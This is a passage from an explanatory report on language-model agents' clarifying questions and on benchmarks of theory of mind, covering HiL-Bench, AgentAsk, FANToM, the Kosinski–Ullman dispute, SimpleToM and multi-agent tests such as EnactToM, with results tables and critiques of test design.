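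In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) used newer models and a harder test. Each of their 300 tasks, half programming and half writing database queries, contains three to five "blockers". These are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that the agent can't reliably guess and often discovers only after starting work. For example, a task might be to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated human, which supplies the missing detail if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

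| Model | Blockers resolved, database | Questions on target, database | Blockers resolved, programming | Questions on target, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the details, but 39% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4's success rate on the programming tasks fell from 67% to 1%.

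Part of this drop comes from the strict design, since an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. Tasks have 3.8 blockers on average, so an agent with a 61% chance of resolving each one would resolve them all in only about one attempt in six. The share of blockers resolved is a better measure of how well the agents ask, and it is still low.

An agent often has to begin the work before it can tell what it doesn't know, so asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but couldn't inspect the database, it resolved only 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could do both.

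Ordinary chat assistants seem to ask more clarifying questions than they used to. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), models scored 24.2% on average for asking such questions, and 12 of the older ones scored below 10%. The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%.

Models don't always ask about ambiguities they can recognise. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites work in which models often recognised an ambiguity when asked about it, but otherwise answered without asking for clarification. This resembles the gap between literal and functional theory of mind, because the model can make the relevant judgement but doesn't act on it.

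These tests all measure questions to a user, and an agent might behave differently with a partner. The most direct evidence about partners is MAST's count of failures between agents, where failing to ask for clarification made up about 12% of the labels.

### Asking too much, or asking the wrong thing

There is less evidence that agents ask too much. The clearest comes from Ambig-SWE, where Llama asked questions about up to 95% of the issues whose descriptions were already complete. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so for 36% when strongly encouraged to ask, but for none under the neutral prompt.

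HiL-Bench suggests that agents can ask too little and too much at the same time. On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 left about two-thirds of the blockers unresolved, yet nearly three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant. Telling it to ask more might only have produced more irrelevant questions. However, HiL-Bench counts a question as irrelevant if it doesn't match one of the planted blockers, so a real colleague might have welcomed some of them.

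In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), six models questioned simulated users about software the users wanted, then wrote down the requirements. Conversations with expert users were short and efficient, while those with vague users were longer and yielded little. Asking improved the requirements overall, but the models that asked most effectively did not necessarily write the best documents.

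An agent may ask a question and then not use the answer. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen sometimes asked the user where the relevant files were, received the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway. Such a question takes the user's time without changing what the agent does. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin and colleagues found a related problem, in which models accepted a clarification but kept working from their old interpretation.

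Asking better questions depends partly on knowing what the other party can answer. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. When the prompt required questions, Claude averaged four per issue and got nearly as much information as Qwen did with six. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that the user didn't know.

Agents may also ask for direction they don't need. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents, including one that had been told to act autonomously, tended to ask their human operators for detailed instructions. Faulty scheduling software may have contributed during part of the study, but the agents did not become noticeably more independent after it was repaired. Shapira and colleagues observed a few agents and did not count their questions.

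Evidence on repeated questions is thinner still, since none of these tests counts how often an agent asks something it has already been told.

### Why training might push either way

Developers train most assistants largely on conversations with a single user and reward them for being helpful. This training could discourage questions, because a complete answer may look more helpful than a question when someone judges one reply at a time. Trinh and colleagues also blame benchmarks, since an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asks.

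In *HumanAgencyBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked less when the prompt told it to act as a helpful assistant. This hints that instructions to be helpful can matter, but the word "helpful" may have had no effect, since the model's score fell with almost any addition to the prompt, including a word limit. Other models were less sensitive to such additions.

The same kind of training could also cause needless questions. A user decides what the task is, so asking the user to decide is often safe. An agent that keeps this habit in a team might ask its partner to approve choices the partner knows nothing about. It might also trust the partner's reply as much as a user's, even though a user usually knows what they want and a partner may only be guessing.

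Both explanations are conjecture. Researchers could test them by training copies of one model on different mixtures of user conversations and teamwork, then comparing how the copies question a partner.

The evidence is firmer that training can improve how models ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for resolving blockers with few wasted questions. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and database work. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, also report more accurate answers and more efficient conversations after reinforcement learning. *Asking What Matters* (2026) bases its training on which kinds of missing information affect whether a programming task succeeds, an approach similar to the value of information.

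### AgentAsk: a third party that asks

AgentAsk (Lin, Yang and colleagues, October 2025) is a small model that reads each message as one agent hands its work to the next and decides, in place of the working agents, whether to insert a question.

Lin, Yang and colleagues first looked for errors at these handoffs in 824 logs. Their annotators sorted the errors into four types and agreed closely. The last column gives the share of AgentAsk's questions after which it judged that the same handoff needed no further question.

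| Error type | Share of errors | Example | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption: a wrong result or fact is passed on | 36.8% | An agent takes "a quarter of the remainder" of a book to mean a quarter of the whole book | 75.4% |
| Data gap: a necessary detail is missing | 29.1% | A plan for a text-processing function doesn't cover empty text, so the code would crash | 82.5% |
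| Referential drift: names or symbols change their meaning | 27.3% | An agent drops the labels for two rounds of an egg hunt and mixes up the players' totals | 58.3% |
| Capability gap: the agent lacks the skill for its task | 6.8% | An economist agent has to say how much a tree has grown and answers "2 years" | 49.5% |

At each handoff, AgentAsk receives the task, the message, its sender and recipient, and some recent history. It first decides whether to ask a question. If so, it picks an error type, chooses an agent and writes one short question. In the book example, it asks the agent that made the mistake whether the quarter refers to what remained after Monday. The agent then corrects its figure for unread pages from 50 to 60. In the tree example, it asks an agent that can do the calculation.

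Lin, Yang and colleagues first had a stronger model label handoffs with the decision it would make, and trained AgentAsk to imitate it. They then used reinforcement learning to teach AgentAsk when a question was worth asking. A question earned +1 if the handoff needed no further clarification and −1 if it did, while staying silent earned 0. The main version of AgentAsk uses Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters.

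On its own, this reward would favour asking a needless question over staying silent, because a message that was already clear needs no further clarification. The full reward discourages this with a penalty for asking repeatedly within a short span and a score for whether the whole task succeeded. When Lin, Yang and colleagues removed the penalty in one programming test, accuracy fell by 2.2 points and the added delay rose from 3% to 18%.

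Adding AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent frameworks raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the framework, in tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The working agents all ran on GPT-4o mini. The headline gain of up to 4.69 points comes from a different setup, in which GPT-5 asks the questions.

In this role, AgentAsk added less than 10% to running costs in the detailed results, while GPT-5 added 18% to 44%. Lin, Yang and colleagues' results show that AgentAsk added a delay of 11% to 19% in several tests, although they put it below 10%. GPT-5 added a delay of 21% to 40%.

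It is less clear that asking caused the improvement. AgentAsk adds a review of every message, and its questions can contain the correction. An agent asked whether the quarter refers to the remainder "rather than the whole book" can easily infer what it got wrong. A fair comparison would include a reviewer that points out errors without asking questions.

In one published example, a question leads an agent to change its answer. A recipe needs 26 cups of water and flour and 8 teaspoons of salt, and the task asks for the combined total. The agent first converts the salt to cups and reports about 26.17 cups. After AgentAsk questions the conversion, the agent adds cups to teaspoons and reports 34. The task's wording does seem to call for that sum, but the first answer makes more sense as a quantity.

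The tests also involve little information asymmetry, because each problem contains the facts needed to solve it. AgentAsk can improve the results by catching misreadings and reasoning errors, even if no agent has misjudged what another knows. A harder test would give each agent facts that the others lack, so AgentAsk would have to identify which agent had the missing fact.

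## How is theory of mind tested in a single language model?

In a written test of theory of mind, a model reads about people and answers questions about what they know or believe. The model has no partner, so the test is much easier to run and score than a joint task. The newest models do very well on the oldest of these tests but still do worse than people on some harder ones.

### Who heard what

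FANToM, which Kim and colleagues published in 2023, is one of the harder tests. It uses transcripts of small talk among several people. Typically, someone leaves, the others mention something new, and the person comes back without having heard it. The model then answers questions about that fact, including what a person believes about it, who could answer a question about it, and who has access to it. Some questions offer a choice of answers, while others require a list or free text.

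A 2026 rerun of the test used 174 of the 870 sets of questions, chosen to preserve the original mix. Under the strictest scoring, a model passes a set only if it correctly answers every question about people's beliefs and knowledge. GPT-5.5 passed 67.4% of sets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each passed more than 60%. In 2023, graduate students scored 87.5%, and the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.3%.

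With 174 sets, GPT-5.5's score has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so a 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of sets. The size of the gap is less certain, because a language model graded the answers in the rerun, while the human score came from the original study, which used a different grading method. The strict score also magnifies small error rates. A model that answered each of eight questions correctly 95% of the time, independently, would pass only 66% of sets.

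The models did much better when choosing between two possible beliefs than when listing everyone who knew something. People in the original study did about equally well in every format. Listing is probably closer to what an agent in a team needs to do, since it has to work out which colleague to ask without being given two options.

In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel joins, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as knowing about it. The models also made the opposite mistake. GPT-5.5, for example, generally credited people with knowledge only when the transcript made it explicit, which tends to make its lists too short.

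Other answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. In one example, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves. Later, Nina enters and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. One model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

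One commenter on the results suggested that the models may sometimes read the conversation differently, based on who people seem to be instead of who was present. The rerun's author agreed that this was a competing explanation and proposed that tests also examine a model's reasons. The commenter's explanation can't account for the mistake about Nathaniel, though, and nobody has counted how many of the failures it does explain.

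### The parts of an item

Most written tests are simpler than FANToM and follow the pattern of the Sally-Anne test. In one example, adapted from *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), Adu puts a flower in a chest and goes to school. While Adu is away, Lin moves the flower to a suitcase and leaves. Adu then comes home. In the altered version, Lin phones Adu to say he is going to move the flower to the suitcase, and Adu believes him.

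| Question | Original story | With the phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: where will Adu look for the flower? | Chest | Suitcase |
| Reality: where is the flower? | Suitcase | Suitcase |
| Memory: where did Adu put the flower? | Chest | Chest |

The reality and memory questions are controls that check whether the model has followed the story.

A model that always named the flower's first location would answer the original story's belief question correctly, and one that always named the current location would pass the altered version. Only a model that gets both right has shown that its answer depends on what Adu has been told.

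### The dispute between Kosinski and Ullman

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of training. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), he found that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old child. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the version of the study he published in 2024 used forty new tasks, written by a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-old children. The two versions are too different for these ages to show a decline in performance.

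In one of Kosinski's tasks, a freezer holds a container of ice cream labeled "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether Anna loves eating ice cream or jam. The answer is jam, because the label is her only information about the contents.

Tomer Ullman responded the same year with small alterations to the tests that should change the answer. If the container is transparent, Anna can see the ice cream, so she must be delighted by the ice cream. In one such case, GPT-3.5 assigned 95% probability to the contents named on the label. Ullman argued that one can accept the tests as valid measures for people and still be sceptical of a model that passes them.

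Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two of the forty tasks and written eight scenarios that one model failed. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser report in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) that he compared this to showing a few white swans to prove that there are no black ones. His objection to the sample was fair, but a larger test soon supported Ullman. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Natalie Shapira and colleagues altered many of Kosinski's stories in the ways Ullman had. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered 18.8% of the transparent-container items correctly. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the models were systematically following the label.

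That result doesn't show which step the models were missing. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) looked for that step by adding one hint at a time to 14 transparent-container stories and running each story 20 times.

| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
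| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacked the common-sense knowledge that a person who looks at a transparent container recognises its contents. This explains the results better than simple pattern matching does, because GPT-4 used the right hint well but gained little from the similar sentence about the label. However, the hint that worked best also states what Anna knows, which the model was supposed to infer, so the 90% result shows only that GPT-4 could use a fact about Anna's knowledge.

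Strachan and colleagues published a broader comparison with people in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of false beliefs and indirect requests but did poorly at recognising a faux pas, a remark that offends someone by accident. Follow-up tests suggested that it could make the necessary inference but tended not to commit to it.

### What newer models do with altered items

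By 2026, Ullman's published examples could easily have been in models' training data. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new items based on the same alterations and tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on them. All four are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off.

In the new version of the transparent-container test, a see-through shoebox labelled "nike shoes" holds children's toys. GPT-5, R1 and Claude with reasoning got full marks on both questions, while Grok-3-mini lost half the marks on one. Claude without reasoning got half marks on both. All four reasoning models also answered correctly in the scenario where Lin phoned Adu.

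None of the models solved one simple-looking variation, in which Adu leaves the flower *on* the chest and Lin moves it *onto* the suitcase. The intended answer is the suitcase, because Adu will see the flower as soon as he walks in. Claude classified this as a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered "chest". In a similar item, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium. GPT-5 got half marks on that item, and every other model failed it.

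De Haan and colleagues suspect that people solve these items by picturing the room, which a language model can't easily do. The wording may also contribute to the errors. The story ends with the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and the question is where he thinks the flower is. "On the chest" is a defensible answer if the question refers to the moment before he looks.

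The same models were nearly perfect on ordinary false-belief stories. In another comparison, from *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models gave the probability that a character would look in each of several containers. GPT-5 assigned about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was, even at its lowest reasoning effort. GPT-4o-mini assigned that container 12% to 35%.

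It is less clear why the newer models do better. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes a model more reliable at reaching answers it could already produce, without giving it a new kind of theory of mind. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels the box "nike shoes" himself. Answering without reasoning, Claude said Jake would believe the label, then corrected itself when asked why. This fits their explanation, but it is one case, and the experiment used very few stories of each type.

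### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Hi-ToM, published in 2023, makes the stories harder by adding layers of belief. Its questions range from where an object really is to fourth-order questions, such as where A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks it is. Small models do poorly on it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports overall scores of 41% for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 33% for GPT-oss-20B. Guessing among the 15 options would give about 7%.

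Larger models answer nearly every Hi-ToM question correctly when they are guided to reconstruct each character's perspective in turn. In *Mind the Perspective* (2026), which used this method, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 scored 100% on 400 Hi-ToM questions, Gemma-4 scored 99.5% and Gemini-3 scored 98.5%. These results don't show how well each model would do if simply asked the questions without the method.

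A high score on fourth-order questions doesn't necessarily show fourth-order reasoning. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal watch someone put a key in a drawer and then leave the room together. Someone else then moves the key. Where does Ann think that Ben thinks that Cal thinks it is? A reader can answer this third-order question correctly ("in the drawer") just by recalling where the three of them last saw the key.

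*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) proposes counting the separate events needed to settle each layer of belief instead of counting the layers. By this measure, the question about the key has an effective order of one, and many questions in existing tests are also shallower than their labels. Four models, when asked directly, averaged 73.5% at first order and 20.0% at fourth order on a new test whose questions have a certified depth. When they were wrong, they often used evidence that would answer a question with fewer layers.

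The models missed about a quarter of the first-order questions, which may be more worrying than their fourth-order results because agents will rarely need fourth-order beliefs.

### Broader tests and harder stories

ToMBench covers eight kinds of task in English and Chinese, including faux pas tests and Strange Stories, in which a reader has to explain why a character said something that isn't literally true. This range can reveal when a model is good at tracking hidden objects but misreads sarcasm or white lies, which a single false-belief score would miss.

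Newer models do well on at least some of this material. GPT-5 got full marks on all seven types of Strange Story that de Haan and colleagues used. Claude and Grok-3-mini each lost marks on a story in which a boy cleans the kitchen and then spills flour everywhere. His father comes in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Both models considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't noticed the flour.

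ExploreToM creates difficult stories on demand, using the A* search algorithm to find ones that a model is likely to get wrong (*Explore Theory of Mind*, 2024). Researchers can generate new stories for each new model, so leaked answers matter less. The results also showed that models were often poor at tracking the state of the world, which they need to do before they can work out who knows about it.

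Training on stories from the same generator raised scores on established tests by up to 29 points. That gain could reflect both real improvement and familiarity with the format. According to Sarıtaş and colleagues, Ullman had warned that a systematic generator lets developers train models on huge numbers of similar examples, which makes later scores harder to interpret.

### Knowing a belief and using it

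All the tests so far mostly ask what someone knows or thinks. *SimpleToM* also asks what the person will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote its two-sentence stories about everyday situations, such as this one: a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
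2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

A model that answers "no" to the first question should say that Mary will pay and that paying was reasonable. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5 in a later version of the paper. GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other strong models scored above 95% on the first question. On the second, GPT-5 and several others scored at least 30% lower. Only o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did reasonably well, with 84.1%. Models generally did even worse on the third.

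GPT-3.5, one of the weaker models, predicted behaviour correctly in 7.6% of cases, where random guessing would give 50%. It predicted that people would act on facts they had no way of knowing.

Saxena and colleagues tested whether the right prompt could close the gap between recognising what a character knows and predicting what the character will do. Llama 3.1 8B recognised what the character knew in 99.4% of SimpleToM's stories but predicted behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. A reminder of the character's mental state raised this to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related example raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model such an example in the prompt, without training, also improved its predictions, but its accuracy at judging the character's behaviour fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

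The reminder's effect suggests that Llama often had the relevant fact available but didn't use it in its prediction. Saxena and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed. The models they tested were small, so the size of the effect may differ in the larger models that run most agents.

SimpleToM comes closer than the other written tests to functional theory of mind, because the model has to use a character's belief to predict or judge what she will do. But the character is a stranger in a story, and the model's answer has no effect on her.

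### Mistakes that recur

Sarıtaş and colleagues reviewed 58 papers, 49 of which had run experiments on language models. Several types of error come up repeatedly:

- **Refusing to infer.** Asked where Juanita will look for a towel when she returns, a model replies that the story doesn't say, although it gives enough information to work this out.
- **Answering a lower-order question.** Asked where John thinks Anne is, a model says where Anne is.
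- **Confusing the order of events.** A model loses track of whether someone left before or after an object moved. Giving a model more worked examples doesn't always help, because it may start naming the object's most recent location by default.
- **Ignoring what people can perceive.** A character leaves a closed room, but the model assumes that she can still see inside.

Models also invented facts, forgot details that appeared far from the question, and assumed without reason that one event had caused another.

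Most of the experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and 42 of the 49 papers tested at least one GPT model. But newer models still make some of these errors. The mistake about Nathaniel depends on the order of events, GPT-5.5 was too reluctant to credit people with knowledge, and the models in *Beyond Belief Nesting* used too few layers when answering questions.

These errors would cause different problems between agents. A coder that refuses to infer what the tester knows may keep asking about it or explain everything again. If the coder instead confuses the order of events, it may assume that the tester saw a message sent before the tester joined the project, and never send the information.

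### How far can the scores be trusted?

A model may have seen a test before. The Sally-Anne story is so widely known that a correct answer to it proves very little, and Claude's remark about a "classic false belief task" shows that a model can recognise this type of test even when the names and objects are new. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to test models with a live partner instead.

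Testers who keep using written stories can write new ones, as de Haan and colleagues did, or generate them with a program. They can also check for memorisation. For example, if a model assigns a much higher probability to the published order of a set of items than to a shuffled one, it has probably seen the set in training. None of this removes the underlying pattern of someone leaving and an object moving, even when the wording is new.

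Models can also pick up on superficial cues. Words such as "sees" and "thinks" signal that a story is about someone's knowledge, so Gu and colleagues left them out of SimpleToM. Another remedy is to include stories in which the character's belief is true. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from a 2025 study that did this with a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories:

| Model | False-belief questions correct | True-belief questions correct | Average |
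|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% |

o1-preview looks perfect when it is tested only on false beliefs. But it was wrong about most of the characters whose beliefs were true, as if every story contained a mistaken belief. More reasoning made o3-mini much better at one kind of question and much worse at the other, leaving its average unchanged. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may perform more evenly on the two, but a false-belief score can still be badly misleading without a true-belief score.

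The prompt can also affect a model's score. A model may tend to choose whichever option comes last, or the letter A over the letter D, whatever the options say. ToMBench therefore shuffles the options five times and takes the model's most frequent choice. In its tests, asking ten models to reason step by step lowered their average score in English by 2.1%, although similar prompts have helped in other studies. FANToM asks about the same belief in several formats and requires every answer to be right, so it is harder for a model to pass just because one wording happens to suit it.

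Some stories are unclear. For SimpleToM, Gu and colleagues had three people check each of 3,600 generated stories and kept only the 1,147 in which all three approved every part. Such checks can remove items like the one about Collin and Nina, but they also favour simple situations, whereas real conversations between agents are often ambiguous.

Giving people the same task as the model can show whether a story is unclear, because if it is, people will disagree about the answer too. Only 17 of the 49 experimental papers that Sarıtaş and colleagues reviewed included this human baseline. Without one, a low score could mean that the model is weak or that the answer key is wrong.

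Testers can also ask a model to explain its answer, which would reveal that it took Nina for Elena in Collin's eyes. De Haan and colleagues gave full marks only when the answer and the reasoning were both right. But a model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so it may explain a lucky guess well or a sound inference badly.

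## How is theory of mind tested when an agent has to work with a partner?

Most written tests measure literal theory of mind (answering questions about another's beliefs), but agents in a team also need functional theory of mind (acting well on those beliefs). To measure the functional kind, a tester has to give the agent a partner and score what the agent does. Agents often do much worse on these tests than their written answers suggest, but the scores are harder to interpret because a joint task can fail for many reasons.

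### Predicting rock without playing paper

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. Testing this with questions works reasonably well for people, who normally use such predictions when deciding how to act. Language models do so less consistently, and a model's prediction about its partner may have no influence on its own choices, a problem that van Duijn and colleagues call the "knowing-doing gap".

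Riemer and colleagues tested this with rock, paper, scissors. The model's partner was a program that played the same move in all 100 rounds, so a player who noticed should have won nearly every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They scored each model by its regret, which is the reward it gave up by not playing the best response:

regret per round = (1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, r*ₜ is the reward of an ideal player in round t, and rₜ is the reward the model received. A model that chooses evenly among the three moves wins as often as it loses, so its regret is 1.

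They also had each model predict the partner's next move, then calculated the regret of a player that always acted on those predictions.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

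Llama 2 70B predicted its partner almost perfectly but played about as badly as random choice. Putting the prediction into the prompt before the model chose its move didn't solve the problem. Mixtral, for example, received predictions that were 92% correct and still had a regret of 0.64.

### What the score mixes together

In another version, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play. The model's regret was 0.24, still worse than the simple program's, even though the program had to learn its partner's habits. Telling the model to maximise its reward lowered its regret to 0.15, and removing the payoff table from the prompt as well lowered it to 0.10.

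A model that already knows its partner's next move doesn't need to infer anything about the partner, so its remaining errors must have another cause. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble reasoning over a long prompt. A bad functional score is therefore weak evidence of poor theory of mind unless the tester has checked that the agent can choose well when it knows everything about its partner.

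A model can also score well without reliably predicting its partner's moves. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) had a regret of only 0.07 against the partner with one move, yet it predicted that partner's moves correctly only 64% of the time. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling, but a player can win this game by repeating whatever won before, without considering its partner. The simple program does something similar by learning which moves win.

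Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition. They care whether an agent adapts to its partner and don't require it to model that partner explicitly. But an agent that has only learned which move works best may struggle when its partner becomes less predictable. Against partners that responded to its moves, the DeepSeek model's regret in rock, paper, scissors rose to 0.91. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, its regret was 4.79, compared with 0.25 for the simple program, although it predicted 89% of its partner's moves. In a third game, Battle of the Sexes, where players gain by coordinating, it did very well with a responsive partner.

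Riemer and colleagues also answer several objections to their position:

- **Choosing evenly is sound play.** In rock, paper, scissors it is the equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. They reply that it protects against the worst possible opponent and wastes the chance to do well with the actual one. This reply is especially strong for cooperating agents, whose partners have no reason to exploit them.
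- **Prediction is enough for some uses.** They agree that an AI system that only advises people may not need functional theory of mind, but an agent that acts for itself does.
- **Training would fix it.** They concede that training on these simple games would probably remove the failures. However, most services don't retrain a model for each new user, so it has to adapt from the conversation alone.
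- **"Broken" is too strong.** They defend the word on the grounds that literal scores could lead someone to deploy an agent that acts badly.

The last point seems overstated. Literal tests are useful and mislead mainly when people treat them as tests of teamwork. The models with the largest gaps are also from 2023 and 2024, so the experiment is better evidence that the two abilities can differ within a model than that they usually do in current models.

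### Questions about a partner's knowledge

Even in tests that consist only of questions, models can do much worse on questions about a partner than on questions about the task. Ishfaq and Melo report that models score above 80% on understanding a coordination setting but below 40% on questions that require them to model a partner's knowledge. Their sources are two 2025 papers, *LLM-Coordination* by Agashe and colleagues and *LLMs Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* by La Malfa and colleagues.

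*LLM-Coordination* includes questions about situations in cooperative games. The games include Overcooked, in which players share a kitchen; Hanabi, a card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own; and two games that involve capture and escape. Some questions test whether the model understands the environment, while others test whether it can reason about its partner or plan jointly. In Overcooked, for example, a tester might ask what is in the pot and then what the other cook is about to do.

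This design helps rule out the possibility that the model misunderstood the game. If a model can identify what is in the pot but can't predict what its partner will do, its problem is more specific. The public files contain 66 theory-of-mind questions. If the lower figure comes from that set, its margin of error is about 12 points either way, which is far too small to explain the gap.

Still, Ishfaq and Melo don't say which models produced these figures or what score guessing would get, which could differ between question types. The questions are also literal tests, because the model can answer them without continuing to play with its partner.

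### Who knows where the bowl goes?

Ishfaq and Melo also mention a result from *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in which models could report a partner's beliefs but scored 0% on a set of hard household tasks. *EnactToM* put teams of agents, usually three, into a simulated 3D home. Each agent could enter only some of the rooms and send only a few messages, and in 57% of the tasks some agents couldn't contact each other directly. Each also had private information, such as which cabinet an object belonged in.

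Suppose agent A puts a bowl on a table in a room that agent B can't enter, and B has to confirm that it is there, so the job isn't finished until B knows about the bowl. Juneja and colleagues count an agent as knowing a fact if it has seen the fact or received a message about it, and they write "agent i knows φ" as K_i(φ). B's knowledge is then K_B(bowl on table). If a third agent, C, has to check that B knows, the goal becomes K_C(K_B(bowl on table)).

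A team completed a task if every object ended up in the right place or state. At the end of the run, Juneja and colleagues also asked each agent what another agent knew, such as what state a partner thought the fridge was in. This let them compare functional and literal theory of mind on the same tasks.

All seven models tested scored 0% on the hard tasks, but this score counts a task as passed only if the model completes it in three separate runs. On single runs, the models completed between 3.3% and 8.3% of the hard tasks. A model with an 8.3% chance of passing each run would pass all three less than 0.1% of the time, so the 0% adds little to the single-run figures. The usual comparison with the 45% average for belief questions is also uneven, because that average comes from single runs.

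The table gives single-run figures for the four models with complete results:

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions passed, standard | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions passed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

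On the hard tasks, every model was much better at answering questions about its partners than at working with them. But on the standard tasks, both Gemini models completed the task more often than they passed the belief questions, and GPT-5.4 did equally well on both.

How the hard tasks were made may explain part of this reversal. An AI agent wrote all the tasks after seeing examples. For the hard set, 90% of those examples were tasks that current models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This process favoured tasks that were hard to complete, but did not similarly favour hard belief questions. All seven models did better on the belief questions in the hard set than in the standard set. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

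Juneja and colleagues tried to rule out failures unrelated to theory of mind. They ran each candidate task with every agent given all the private information, and rejected the task if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were physically impossible. The check shows that agents can complete a task when they know everything, but it doesn't measure how reliably each of the seven models would do so.

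They also read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, the only agent that knew which table to use tried to message a partner it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to one it could. In another, an agent repeatedly asked its partner to act in a room the partner couldn't enter, wasting two messages. These look like failures to use a model of the partner, but the belief questions came only at the end of each run. An agent that answered correctly at the end may not have known the answer when it sent the wrong message.

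### Scoring an agent's forecasts

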